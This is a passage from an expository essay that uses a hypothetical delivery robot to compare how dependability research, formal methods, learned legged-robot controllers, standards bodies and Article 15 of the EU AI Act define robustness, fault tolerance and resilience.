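| Permanent or transient | Transient | Transient | Transient |

The ray and the wrong weight each fit a fault class, and in each case the system had a plausible vulnerability. The memory lacked shielding or error correction, and the software accepted 2 kilograms without checking whether the motors were working harder than that load would require. Engineers still use these categories. For instance, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) classifies perception faults by persistence and by whether they occur in hardware or software, and gives a bit flip caused by electromagnetic interference as an example of a transient fault.

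Fog is harder to classify. Avizienis and colleagues include "the physical world with its natural phenomena" in a system's use environment and say that faults originating there may affect the system. Fog fits this description, but they define natural faults as physical faults, meaning hardware faults, and fog does not change the robot's hardware.

A defender of the classification could point out that natural faults need not break anything. Avizienis and colleagues allow them to enter through an interface, as power surges and noise on an input line do, and light similarly enters the robot through its lens. The comparison is reasonable but not quite right. Noise on a line gives the receiver a different value from the one transmitted, whereas a camera pointed at fog gets a correct image of fog. That image is inadequate only because it doesn't show a pedestrian the robot needed to see.

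Alternatively, fog might only activate a fault, rather than being one itself. The taxonomy allows this, because a dormant internal fault can become active through "environmental conditions", which Avizienis and colleagues mention separately from external faults. The dormant fault might come from the development of the perception software, if the developers trained it only on clear images, or from the specification. In the earlier report, Avizienis and colleagues describe how a specifier leaves out a function, the builders therefore never build it, and nobody notices until it is needed. In this case, the missing function is detecting people in fog, or at least stopping when the robot can't see far enough.

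Work on automated driving generally treats weather as a condition that activates a fault. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) uses the term "safety faults" for problems that stem from inadequate specifications and from the limits of sensors and AI. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the condition that activates the weakness includes the pedestrian's presence and can also include adverse weather, such as fog. This seems a good reason not to call fog an external fault, since the pedestrian is also outside the robot and also necessary for the error, and nobody would call the pedestrian a fault.

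*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also treats weather and glare as external factors that trigger a weakness, but distinguishes such weaknesses from ordinary systematic failures and errors. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) instead lists operating conditions inconsistent with those considered during training among the faults that can affect a machine-learning component in operation. Fog would then be a fault for a robot trained in clear weather but not for one trained in fog. It is sensible to place the fault in the mismatch between the robot and the weather, but the fault is then neither inside nor outside the system.

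Heat raises the same difficulty as fog. If someone heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that defeat its security, Avizienis and colleagues classify the heating as an external hardware fault. By the same reasoning, a heatwave that caused the same errors would be an external natural fault. But *Injecting Hallucinations* describes an unstable connection to a laser scanner that fails only at certain temperatures. In that case, the fault is the connection, and the temperature triggers it. Whether heat is a fault or only triggers one seems to depend on how much heat the part should withstand.

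Whether fog is an external fault also affects what we can call robustness. If it is, a robot that copes with fog is robust in the 2004 sense, as most people would expect. If fog only activates an internal fault, the same robot is tolerating a development fault, and "robustness" no longer covers one of its most familiar examples. Laprie's later slides add "system faults" to hardware and software faults. The new category might include fog, but the slides do not define it.

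This is a practical problem as well as a verbal one. Avizienis and colleagues want users to know the possible fault classes so that they can decide which ones to include in a specification. A specifier who used the paper's examples to consider the external natural classes would think of radiation, solar flares, power surges and noisy lines, but nothing in those examples would lead them to consider fog.

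### What the view gains

Fog fits this view awkwardly, but the view has clear advantages. One is that engineers can trace a single chain of causes through the whole system. Fog or a cosmic ray leads to a wrong value, which spreads until a safeguard stops it or the service fails. In the failure forecasting that Avizienis and colleagues describe, analysts rank combinations of events that may include both component failures and environmental conditions. A combined analysis suits real accidents better than two separate ones would, because fog may be harmless until the robot's laser scanner also breaks down.

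The four means of achieving dependability apply to external faults as well as internal ones. In their earlier report, Avižienis and colleagues list shielding as prevention against physical faults, training and "foolproof" packages as prevention against interaction faults, and firewalls as prevention against malicious faults. In 2004 they write that fault tolerance applies to all classes of faults. To deal with fog, the company could keep the robot indoors on bad mornings (prevention), test it in a fog chamber and correct what goes wrong (removal), estimate how many hours of fog it will meet each year (forecasting), and fit a radar that still works when the camera doesn't (tolerance).

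Engineers can use these methods without calling the environment a fault, so the methods are a weaker argument for the 2004 vocabulary than they first appear. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) applies prevention, removal, forecasting and tolerance to uncertainty instead of to faults. It argues that prevention and removal alone cannot reduce uncertainty enough in an open environment, so systems must also tolerate unforeseen scenarios.

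A better argument concerns responsibility. Under the Toulouse definitions, a designer can avoid blame for a failure by leaving conditions out of the specification. Avizienis and colleagues mostly prevent this by counting omissions in the description of the use environment as faults. A designer who deploys a robot in a foggy city with a specification that never mentions fog has introduced a fault, and cannot blame the weather for a resulting collision.

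The number of faults counted depends on how a fault is defined. *The Safety Shell* (2023) reports the causes of disengagements, in which automated driving ended during a supervised test. Faults caused 14 per cent of them, and functional insufficiencies caused 69 per cent. A functional insufficiency is a weakness of specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when nothing is broken. Avizienis and colleagues would count an inadequate specification or design as a development fault, so under their definitions faults could account for up to 83 per cent of disengagements.

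### Faults that come to light after the failure

The main objection is that people often identify a vulnerability only after it has done harm. The robot's camera and software had passed every test before the foggy morning, and only after the collision do its engineers say that it was vulnerable to fog all along. The same could happen with artificial snow from a film crew, or with a crowd in mirrored costumes. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) notes that an open driving environment can expose a vehicle to a nearly infinite set of conditions. If each condition that could defeat the robot reveals another internal fault, the robot contains an unlimited number of faults, and no amount of work will remove them all. The same would be true of any system in an open world, so an investigator would learn nothing from being told that a system had a fault.

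The argument from vulnerability is also somewhat circular on this reading. If the only evidence for the internal fault is that the environment caused a failure, no failure could count against the claim that an internal fault is necessary for failure.

Avizienis and colleagues would probably accept part of this objection. They write that faults are unavoidable, that no system is totally reliable or safe, and that specifications are likely to contain faults too. They consider a system dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable, so a dependable system can contain any number of dormant faults. They also concede that people often recognise a deliberate but harmless-looking design decision as a fault only after a failure.

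Their better reply relies on the definition of a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. On this definition, a physical property that helped to bring about a failure is a vulnerability only if someone judges it to be a cause, and judges the failure against what the system was meant to do as well as what the specification says. If the company meant the robot to deliver meals all year in a city with foggy autumns, its blindness in fog is a fault, even if no document mentions fog. The same blindness is not a fault if the company built the robot for the corridors of a shopping centre. Randell (2004), in *Facing Up to Faults*, goes further and makes failure a matter of judgment too. On his account, a system fails when another system judges, or could in principle have judged, that its activity or inactivity is a failure. He wants the concepts to work for badly specified systems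 with uncertain boundaries, and a robot on a pavement fits that description.

This reply answers the charge that everything becomes a fault, but it weakens the argument from vulnerability. If what counts as a vulnerability depends on reasonable judgment, some failures will involve no vulnerability. A sensible investigator would not blame the robot for being crushable by a lorry, and might not blame it for the mirrored costumes either. Failures then usually involve a vulnerability but don't have to, and those that don't are close to what Lussier and colleagues wanted the word "robustness" for. The 2004 view makes this group smaller by excluding fog in a foggy city, but some cases remain.

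Appealing to intended function also requires knowing what that function is. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (2022), which adopts the 2004 definitions, says that the exact constraints of correct behaviour cannot always be determined for complex robots. For driving, *Finding Critical Scenarios* counts a vehicle's inability to survive another road user's tolerable misbehaviour as an insufficiency of the vehicle, but says that no known method completely defines the conditions in which the vehicle should work. The line between a weak vehicle and a vehicle outside its proper conditions may therefore be vague.

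Judges with different viewpoints can also name different causes for the same event. After the collision in the fog, the manufacturer may say that it built the robot for normal weather, and the pedestrian's lawyer may answer that fog is normal weather in that city. Avizienis and colleagues expect such disputes at least over faults due to incompetence, and they say that a board of inquiry or a court will probably have to decide those cases.

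## The view that one property covers both

Disputes over whether fog is a fault, or whether every failure reveals a vulnerability, are about where trouble comes from. Some researchers think designers don't need to answer that question. In their view, an autonomous machine needs a single property, the ability to keep giving good service in adverse conditions, and a broken motor and a low sun both test it. Support for this view comes from dependable computing, the mathematics of proving programs correct, and machine learning for robot control.

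### Resilience as tolerance of change

Laprie's definition of resilience as dependability that persists through changes dates from a conference in Anchorage in June 2008, according to slides from the DEOS International Symposium (2010). In his own slides, Laprie calls the idea "change tolerance" and presents it as a generalisation of fault tolerance. He adds that computer engineers had been using "resilient" for more than thirty years, mostly to mean "fault-tolerant".

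The slides classify changes by how long they take, by whether anyone foresaw them and by their nature, which can be functional, environmental or technological. The old fault classes fall under the nature of the change. Functional changes include specification faults, environmental changes include interaction faults, and technological changes include development faults and physical faults. An engineer can therefore still record that the delivery robot's motor burnt out and that its operator made a mistake, but no longer uses that record to decide which property the robot lacked.

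"Change" is an awkward word for the low sun, which returns every clear evening. When the robot stopped, the street was different only from what the robot's designers had assumed. LAAS's *Adaptive fault tolerance*, a web page from the Toulouse laboratory where Lussier and colleagues had proposed their division, handles this better by describing resilience as a system's ability to satisfy its safety properties although an assumption has changed. The designers assumed that the camera would deliver a usable picture and that each motor would deliver its torque. On each of the robot's two bad days, one of those assumptions failed, and under this definition the two days need nothing else in common.

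There is also a practical reason to plan for both together, which is that the surroundings affect which faults a machine will have. De Florio and Blondia (2015), in *On the Requirements of New Software Development*, give the example of a spacecraft near the sun, where a solar flare can change the kind of faults to expect in the middle of a mission. They propose treating the expected faults as a function of time and adjusting the protection to match. Their tool stores several copies of a variable and takes a majority vote whenever a program reads it. If there are 2n + 1 copies and the largest group that agrees has m members, the tool computes a risk

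r = (2n + 1 − m)/n if m > n, and r = 1 otherwise.

With seven copies, n is 3. If one copy dissents, r = 1/3 and the tool does nothing. If two dissent, r = 2/3, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so the tool adds two copies. After 1,000 consecutive reads without disagreement, it removes two. It always keeps between 3 and 11 copies. The tool measures only the damage, so it responds to a flare without any information about flares.

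*Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of teams of robots, distinguishes robustness from resilience by how the team responds. A robust team withstands adverse conditions without changing its structure, while a resilient team withstands unexpected conditions by transforming itself, for instance by reorganising which robot does what. If one delivery robot stops and its neighbours divide up its meals, the fleet has been resilient, whether the motor or the sun caused the stop.

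The survey sorts "stressors" (disturbances of any sort) by whether the robots have a model of them and whether somebody with goals is behind them. Changing light is on its list of typical stressors for perception, and sensors that behave abnormally are on its list for estimation. It then sorts the possible approaches with a little notation. Let f be the team's performance, x its decisions, and φ the numbers that describe the stressor. The approaches differ in when the team settles φ:

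- A pre-operative approach fixes φ beforehand and chooses x to maximise f. A fleet that always keeps two spare robots at the depot does this, and it keeps them there on quiet evenings too.
- An intra-operative approach chooses x and φ together while the team works. The fleet might estimate during the evening how many robots are dropping out and send spares to match.
- A post-operative approach works out φ afterwards from past data, so the fleet is better prepared the next day.

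Prorok and colleagues conclude that no pre-operative approach can deal with a stressor outside the robots' model. This is true by definition, since a stressor that the designers had modelled would not be outside the model. But it shows that the distinction that matters most to them is whether the designers anticipated the stressor. This puts an anticipated motor failure in the same group as anticipated rain, and a software error that nobody suspected in the same group as the confetti.

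The term "resilience" does not always remove the older division, though. Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, uses it to cover robustness, redundancy and resourcefulness, but lists resilience against internal faults and resilience against environmental threats as separate research themes. Alexis separates them because they require different capabilities. To respond to an internal fault, a robot has to observe its own condition, detect the failure and estimate its severity. For environmental threats, Alexis asks mainly for varied sensors, a capable body, good planning and the ability to recognise when a situation is beyond the robot.

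### A fault as any unwanted step

Computer scientists who prove properties of programs drop the question of origin more radically. Arora and Gouda (1993), in *Closure and convergence*, defined what it means for a system to tolerate a class of faults. Roohitavaf and Kulkarni (2015), in *Stabilization and Fault-Tolerance in Presence of Unchangeable Environment Actions*, adapt that definition. Its central idea is that a program has a set of possible states, and a fault is a set of steps from one state to another. The definition doesn't include what caused a step, such as a loose wire or a gust of wind.

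Suppose the delivery robot has only three states: on its route, off its route, and stuck in a flower bed. Its program keeps it on the route when it is there and steers it back when it is off the route, but cannot get it out of the flower bed.

The program's *invariant* is the set of states in which it meets its specification and which it never leaves by its own steps. Here that set contains only "on route". The fault is a single step from "on route" to "off route". The *fault span* is a set of states that the robot can't leave even while faults keep occurring, and here "on route" and "off route" are enough. Arora and Gouda require closure, which means that faults never push the system out of the fault span, and convergence, which means that the system returns to the invariant once the faults stop. The robot satisfies both, because it steers back whenever nothing is pushing it. It therefore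 tolerates this class of faults.

If a fault can also take the robot from "off route" to "stuck", the fault span has to grow to include all three states. The robot may be stuck in the flower bed when the faults stop, and it will stay there. Convergence fails, so the robot does not tolerate this larger class of faults.

A gust, a shove from a child, or a flipped bit in the steering software could each move the robot from "on route" to "off route", and the proof would be the same in each case. This is a good argument for the view that one property covers both, because the proof needs no information about causes. It does depend on the choice of states. A dead motor would need its own states, since the robot may no longer be able to steer back, and whoever writes the model has to think of adding them.

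Faults can call for different kinds of tolerance even under a single definition of the term. Kulkarni and Arora (1998), in *Multitolerance*, use "robustness" for coping with both environmental variation and faults, but they say that giving a system the same tolerance to every class of fault is often "inappropriate, inefficient, or impossible". The delivery robot should probably correct a flipped bit without the customer noticing, but if a street is flooded, stopping somewhere safe is enough.

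### The heat under a pressure cooker

Roohitavaf and Kulkarni also found that they could not treat everything unwelcome as a fault. Their algorithms repair existing programs to tolerate faults, which required a separate category, "unchangeable environment actions". They explain why using the example of a pressure cooker on a stove that is always on.

The cooker's pressure is normal below 4. At 4 or 5, a vent lowers the pressure by 1 at each step. The fault in this example is a blocked vent, which lets the pressure keep rising until it reaches 6. A safety valve then opens and brings it below 4 at once. The designers want to prove that the pressure always returns below 4, whatever state the cooker starts in.

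If heating counts as a fault, the proof fails even though the real cooker is safe. In this mathematics a fault may happen but never has to, so the cooker could stay at pressure 4 with a blocked vent forever, never reaching the pressure at which the valve opens. The method also assumes that faults eventually stop, but the stove keeps heating.

Counting heating as part of the program fails for a different reason. The repair algorithm can add and delete the program's steps, so it might "repair" the cooker by deleting the heat. The designers have to treat heating as something that will happen and that they can't change. They also need a limit on how fast it happens. If the stove can act after every step of the vent, the pressure can alternate between 4 and 5 forever. If the vent takes two steps for each step of the stove, the vent brings the pressure from 5 down to 3.

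The heat is therefore both a threat and a help, whereas Roohitavaf and Kulkarni treat faults as purely disruptive. The delivery robot can depend on its surroundings in the same way. A robot that waits in a doorway until the low sun has gone behind a roof relies on the sun's movement. If its designers modelled that movement as a fault, they could not prove that the robot would ever leave the doorway.

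This restores a distinction between the environment and faults, though not quite the one that Lussier and colleagues wanted. An "environment action" in this sense can come from a component inside the machine that the designers bought from another company and can't modify, while the blocked vent is a fault even if the blockage came from outside. The proof depends on whether a step is certain to keep happening and whether the designers can change it, and the step's location doesn't determine either. Because the proofs need two categories, they somewhat weaken the view that one property covers both, but they give little support to either of the 2004 papers.

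### One controller for stairs and dead motors

Robots that learn to walk provide the most concrete evidence for a single property. Engineers train them with reinforcement learning, usually in simulation. A policy, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands, improves by trial and error according to a numerical reward. Rapid Motor Adaptation (Kumar, Fu, Pathak and Malik, 2021), developed for a four-legged robot, is an influential early example. During training, a network compresses the robot's payload, the friction of the ground, the strength of the motors and other quantities from the simulator into one short vector. On the real robot, another network estimates that vector from the robot's recent movements. A heavy load and a weak motor may affect the vector similarly, which does no harm as long as the same commands help with both.

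In reinforcement learning, "environment" usually means everything outside the policy, including the robot's own body, which encourages people to group faults with changes in the environment. *DeepCPG Policies for Robot Locomotion* (2023), for example, describes an experiment with a broken robot leg as an "environment change".

Researchers have since deliberately trained policies on damage. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Saving the Limping*, locked joints in simulation and then ran the resulting controller on a physical robot without further tuning. This approach has become common, and *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) lists several variants for four-legged robots.

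In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to handle both stepped ground and motors that lose power. They simulated 8,192 copies of Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot with twelve joints, on pyramids with steps of 4, 8 and 12 centimetres. At a random moment in each run, one random joint lost most of its torque, and the loss became total as the policy improved. The policy receives a map of the ground around each foot, but it has to infer a joint failure from its last three sets of body and joint readings.

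They then tested each trained policy on 1,024 simulated robots, cutting power to one joint after five seconds. Their design kept closer to the commanded speed and stayed up longer than simplified versions of itself, though a version with perfect information did better still. It also climbed stairs of a size it had not trained on. The physical robot kept walking with a dead knee motor, but only on flat ground, because it had no system for mapping terrain. So the evidence that one policy handles both problems at once comes from simulation.

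*DreamFLEX* (Lee, Nahrendra and colleagues, 2025) provides better outdoor evidence. Its policy trained on rough ground and stairs, with joints that locked or weakened, and then controlled a small Unitree Go1 robot on gravel, tree roots, slopes and stairs. Most of the faults were artificial, but one occurred on its own when the motors of the front right leg overheated during the summer tests and stopped working. The robot changed its gait and kept walking. Investigators might disagree about whether the weather or the motors caused that failure, but the policy worked without identifying the cause.

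However, it used an explicit estimate of which joint had failed. Lee and colleagues compared three versions on rough simulated ground at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second and averaged the error over twelve fault conditions.

| Version of the policy | Mean speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|
| No separate estimate of joint faults | 0.281 |
| Fault estimate supplied as one more input | 0.243 |
| Fault estimate also adjusts the policy's summary of robot and terrain | 0.179 |

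The error fell by more than a third when the policy handled joint faults separately from everything else. An improvement this large suggests that the difference between damage and terrain matters for control.

Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, divide the work further by training a separate "expert" network for each of four conditions: no failure, a failed front leg, a failed hind leg, and two failed hind legs. A diagnosis network, modelled on Rapid Motor Adaptation, picks the expert. On rough ground the experts earned higher rewards than a single policy after a failure, and the gap was widest when both hind legs had failed and the robot had to drag its body. With no failure the two designs performed about equally. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because together they have more parameters than the single policy.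 They also take more training, because each expert learns only from the simulated robots with its own failure.

Each expert in that experiment had to handle all of the terrain, so the result supports treating severe damage separately more than it supports a general distinction between faults in the machine and changes in the environment. A single policy may be enough when a fault requires a modified walk, but not when it requires a different way of moving.

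These three papers measure speed error, survival time or reward. None reports how often a robot completed its task, so it is hard to say how often such a robot would deliver a meal. Survival in simulation can also make a policy look better than it is. In *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (2024), an ordinary policy kept some simulated robots going with a locked leg, but the leg kept touching the ground and sliding, which would not have worked on a real robot.

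### Who chooses the training conditions

Even a policy that handled terrain and damage perfectly would not show that handling them is a single requirement. Before training, someone has to decide which failures and which terrains to include. Gravina and colleagues chose power loss in one joint and steps of up to 12 centimetres. Their results don't show that the policy would cope if a joint jammed or if two lost power together.

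A robot with twelve joints, each of which can lock or weaken, has 24 possible single faults and 264 possible pairs. A company that can't train on all of them for every surface has to choose, and it would need repair records to choose the faults and a survey of the streets to choose the surfaces. It would still have to make these two lists separately, even though one policy can learn from both.

The researchers also reward a damaged robot differently. Gravina and colleagues reward the policy for putting its feet down on schedule, but exempt legs with a fault. Turrisi and colleagues stop rewarding the robot for holding its body at the right height once two legs have failed. These allowances are sensible, but they depend on the simulator's data about which joints are broken, so the researchers had to separate faults from other sources of trouble when they wrote the reward, even though the policy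 may not need to.

A defender of the undivided view can answer that users see only the service. A restaurant could require that 98 of every 100 meals arrive within forty minutes over a year, whatever the cause of any delay. That is one requirement, and arguably the one that matters most to the restaurant. If motor failures make 1 meal in 100 late and low sun makes 2 late, the company misses its target, and it may fix whichever problem is cheaper. But the company can't wait a year to find out whether its robot is good enough. To predict the total, it has to estimate how often each kind of trouble will occur and how the robot will respond, and for that it needs the two lists again.

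Better learning might shorten the lists of failures that robots must be trained on. *Contrastive Forward Prediction Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Fault-Tolerant Legged Robots* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller that predicts the robot's next state, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the error to correct its commands. The error can come from soft ground or a damaged joint, and the controller corrects for it without identifying the cause. It coped with locked joints although it had never trained on them. This is the best evidence here that a robot can handle a failure it wasn't trained on, although the researchers still had to think of that failure to test it.

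## What standards, law and research fields mean by the two words

The three views come from people who study robots or dependable computers. Many people who have to judge a robot, such as buyers, regulators and image-recognition specialists, learned "robustness" and "fault tolerance" elsewhere. IEEE, an engineers' association, defined both terms in its 1990 software glossary, IEEE 610.12. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have since defined them for software quality and for AI. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compares many of those definitions, some from drafts. NIST, the American standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes robustness a legal requirement. Several research fields also use the two terms in their own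 ways.

| Field or document | What "robustness" covers | What "fault tolerance" covers | Is an environment change a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 610.12 (1990) | Invalid inputs, stressful environmental conditions | Hardware and software faults | No |
| ISO/IEC 25010 (2011) | Not a listed quality | Hardware and software faults | No |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2022 draft) | Any circumstances, including unseen or hostile data and harsh conditions | As in 25010 | No |
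| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) and 22989 (2021 draft) | Any circumstances; includes reliability and resilience | In TR 24028, disruption, faults and failures within the system | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | A variety of circumstances, including unanticipated uses | No definition | Not addressed |
| Machine learning | Shifted, corrupted or adversarial inputs | Little used, mostly for hardware errors and crashes | No |
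| Robust control | A stated range of disturbances and model errors | Broken sensors, actuators or other parts | No |
| Software robustness testing | Exceptional inputs | Not what it measures | No, but an input can activate a fault |
| Swarm robotics | Usually the loss of robots | Often the same thing | No; coping with it is "flexibility" |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment | No separate term | It can be |

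Most of these usages distinguish environment changes from faults, as Lussier and colleagues did, but few also reserve "robustness" for coping with environment changes. Of these usages, only the AI Act's places faults in the environment, as the 2004 taxonomy does.

### Standards that disagree

Suppose a restaurant's ordering software sends the delivery robot a meal weight of minus 2 kilograms, and the robot rejects the figure and requests it again. Under IEEE 610.12 this is robustness, because the figure is an invalid input. ISO/IEC 9126-1, a later software standard, calls it fault tolerance. Its definition of that term, as given in the glossary of Squoring, a maker of software-quality tools, covers software faults and any "infringement of its specified interface", which a negative weight surely is. The definition in ISO/IEC 25010, which replaced 9126-1, mentions only hardware and software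 faults. An engineer who reads "fault-tolerant" in an old contract therefore needs to know which standard the contract follows.

The same glossary lists a second IEEE sense of fault tolerance, the number of faults a system can withstand before normal operation suffers. A robot that drives normally with any one of its four motors dead, but not with two, has a fault tolerance of one. Robustness has no equivalent count, because changes in the environment, such as the change in light at sunset, can't be counted the way failed motors can.

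The AI standards disagree about how robustness relates to reliability. In the draft of ISO/IEC 25059, robustness is one part of reliability, along with fault tolerance, availability and other qualities. In ISO/IEC TR 24028 and the draft of 22989, robustness includes reliability. Both can be true only if the two words mean the same thing, but the standards use them for different qualities. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed 25059 as under development in July 2026, so ISO and IEC may still resolve the disagreement.

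A dead motor is a circumstance, so the phrase "any circumstances", read literally, makes robustness in 25059 include the fault tolerance that the same standard lists as a separate quality. The draft defines robustness as a "degree" where 22989 has "ability", and Wang and colleagues take the change as a sign that robustness should be measurable. But nobody can measure a degree of performance under any circumstances until someone lists the circumstances, and the result will depend on the list.

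Wang and colleagues suggest separating robustness from fault tolerance by whether the trouble is internal or external, much as the Toulouse group did. They also report that other researchers disagree. Barmer and colleagues include errors in the model itself under robustness, and Zhang and colleagues include disturbances to the data, the learning program or the software framework.

The boundary is especially hard to draw for training data. Wang and colleagues treat this data as a component of the system, so they connect its quality with fault tolerance, and the data the system receives in use with robustness. If the delivery robot's makers trained it without pictures of low sun, its failure at sunset concerns both fault tolerance and robustness, because the gap in the training set is internal and the sun is external.

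### Testers, control engineers and machine-learning researchers

Software testers measure robustness by trying to make programs crash. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues feed a program values from a dictionary of inputs that have caused trouble before, such as −1 or "not a number". They then work backwards to check whether anything outside the robot could cause the same crash. They found that the navigation program on a Husky, a wheeled research robot, crashed when the product of two map coordinates was negative or very large. Destinations in one strip along the lower part of the map triggered it.

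They had first modified the code slightly so that it used the relevant map messages. In the original code, nobody could have triggered the bug from outside. The example is still useful because most of the dangerous destinations were valid. IEEE 610.12 defines robustness in terms of invalid inputs and stressful conditions, and an ordinary destination is neither, so this robustness test found a plain programming fault. Random testing would have needed about 60,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of hitting the strip.

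In control engineering, a robust controller is one that works although the engineer's model of the machine is wrong by up to a stated amount. Suppose the delivery robot's motors push with a force k(w − v), where w is the speed it wants and v its actual speed, and drag pushes back with a force bv. At a steady speed the forces balance, so

v = kw/(k + b).

Let w be 1 metre per second, k be 90 and b be 10, with k and b in newtons per metre per second. The robot then travels at 90/100 = 0.90 metres per second. If wet sand doubles the drag, b rises to 20 and the speed falls to 90/110 = 0.82 metres per second. If the motors instead lose half their strength on dry pavement, k falls to 45 and the speed is also 0.82 metres per second (45/55).

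A control engineer could call this controller robust in both cases, since the speed falls by only about 9 per cent and the equation does not show whether the sand or the motors caused the fall. Control engineers have a separate field for broken parts, called fault-tolerant control. Some of its methods detect the fault and switch to another controller. Others use one fixed controller that can withstand a list of expected faults, which is robust control applied to faults. Control engineers also have the useful habit of stating the range over which a controller is robust, here a drag of 10 to 20.

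Machine-learning researchers also use a range, but they usually measure it on the input. In the definition that Wang and colleagues take from Leino and colleagues, a network F is locally robust at an image x, within a distance δ, if

‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies F(x) = F(x′).

A network is robust at an image x if every image within a distance δ of x gets the same label as x. The label does not have to be right, so a network that labels every image "pavement" is perfectly robust. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and δ is 0.03, a proof of robustness covers small disturbances that an attacker might add. It does not cover low sun, which can brighten a dark pixel from 0.2 to 1, a change of 0.8. For weather and light, researchers more often test "corruption robustness" by measuring how well a network does on blurred, rainy or brightened images.

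Not all definitions of robustness include attacks. Wang and colleagues include them, but Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, treat them as a security matter and define robustness as sustained performance when the task or the environment changes. They add that robustness is relative because such changes can make a task harder for any system. A robot that completes a tenth fewer deliveries in a snowstorm may be very robust if comparable robots complete half as many as usual.

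### Swarms, where the words nearly change places

Swarm roboticists build groups of many simple robots that coordinate without a leader. *Swarm Robotics: A Review from the Swarm Engineering Perspective* (Brambilla et al., 2013) defines robustness as the ability to cope with the loss of individual robots, and flexibility as the ability to cope with different environments and tasks. Under the definitions used in Toulouse, the first ability would be fault tolerance and much of the second would be robustness.

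Using "robustness" to mean tolerating the loss of robots makes sense for a swarm, because its designers expect some robots to fail and include enough for the others to carry on. This usage is not universal, however. Şahin (2005), an influential early paper on swarm robotics, also included disturbances in the environment under robustness, and used "flexibility" mainly for handling different tasks.

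A hypothetical fleet of twenty delivery robots can serve its district as long as sixteen are working. If each robot independently has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down on a given evening, the chance that at least sixteen keep working is about 99.7 per cent, and a swarm researcher could reasonably call the fleet robust. But if low sun blinds every camera at once on 5 per cent of evenings, the fleet fails on all of those evenings, however many spare robots it has. The swarm researcher would call it robust but not flexible, and a roboticist from Toulouse would call it fault-tolerant but not robust.

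Part of this disagreement is about where the system's boundary lies. A dead robot is a broken component if the system is the whole fleet, but an obstacle in the environment if the system is the robot behind it on the pavement. When the second robot steers around the dead one, it is robust in the Toulouse sense, and that also makes the fleet robust in the swarm sense.

Swarm researchers have also questioned whether swarms are robust in the field's own sense of the word. Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, studied robots that move together towards a beacon. A robot that failed completely did little harm, but one whose motors failed while its other parts kept working could hold the group back, because its neighbours still treated it as a member. Larger swarms have more of these partly failed robots, so adding robots can make the swarm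 less reliable. They called the property they studied "fault tolerance", so even this field does not use one word consistently.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act's robustness requirement applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in listed areas such as employment and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. A delivery robot's AI would most likely qualify, if at all, as a safety component.

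Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires the systems it covers to withstand, as well as they can, "errors, faults or inconsistencies" inside the system or in its environment, particularly those caused by interaction with people and other systems. It adds that redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, may achieve robustness. The law therefore applies one requirement to both internal and environmental problems and has no separate term for fault tolerance, which is close to the view that one property covers both.

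Paragraph 4 clearly covers the dead motor, but the low sun is less certain. The sun is not an error or a fault in any ordinary sense, though one might call it inconsistent with the pictures the robot trained on. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces *Recital 75*, the Act's explanatory text on robustness. It adds "unexpected situations" to the list and suggests that a system should be able to interrupt its operation safely when it leaves predetermined boundaries. Recitals explain a law but are not strictly binding, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out. The paper also notes that the Act does not define robustness, and it matches paragraph 4 to what machine-learning researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which covers noise and shifts in data and so would include the low sun.

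Redundancy meets the requirement better for faults in the robot than for changes in its environment, because low sun blinds identical cameras at the same time. A provider who relied on redundancy, the one technique the article names, could end up with a robot that tolerates faults well but still stops whenever the sun is low. The "fail-safe plans" are more useful here, since stopping in a doorway is a reasonable response to either a fault or low sun.

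The law is also unclear about how much resilience it requires. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of robustness, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. For example, adding a laser scanner that costs more than the rest of the robot might be possible but not appropriate.

If someone blinds the camera with a laser pointer, the image goes white as it does at sunset, but because the attack is deliberate, it falls under paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck call this split artificial, because the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers both unintentional and intentional threats. The AI Act nevertheless treats a certificate under that law as evidence that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Nolte, Rateike and Finck also point out that Article 15 applies to whole systems, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly test models. A robot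 could therefore be legally robust even if its neural network fails in bright sunlight, provided that another component, such as a radar, compensates.

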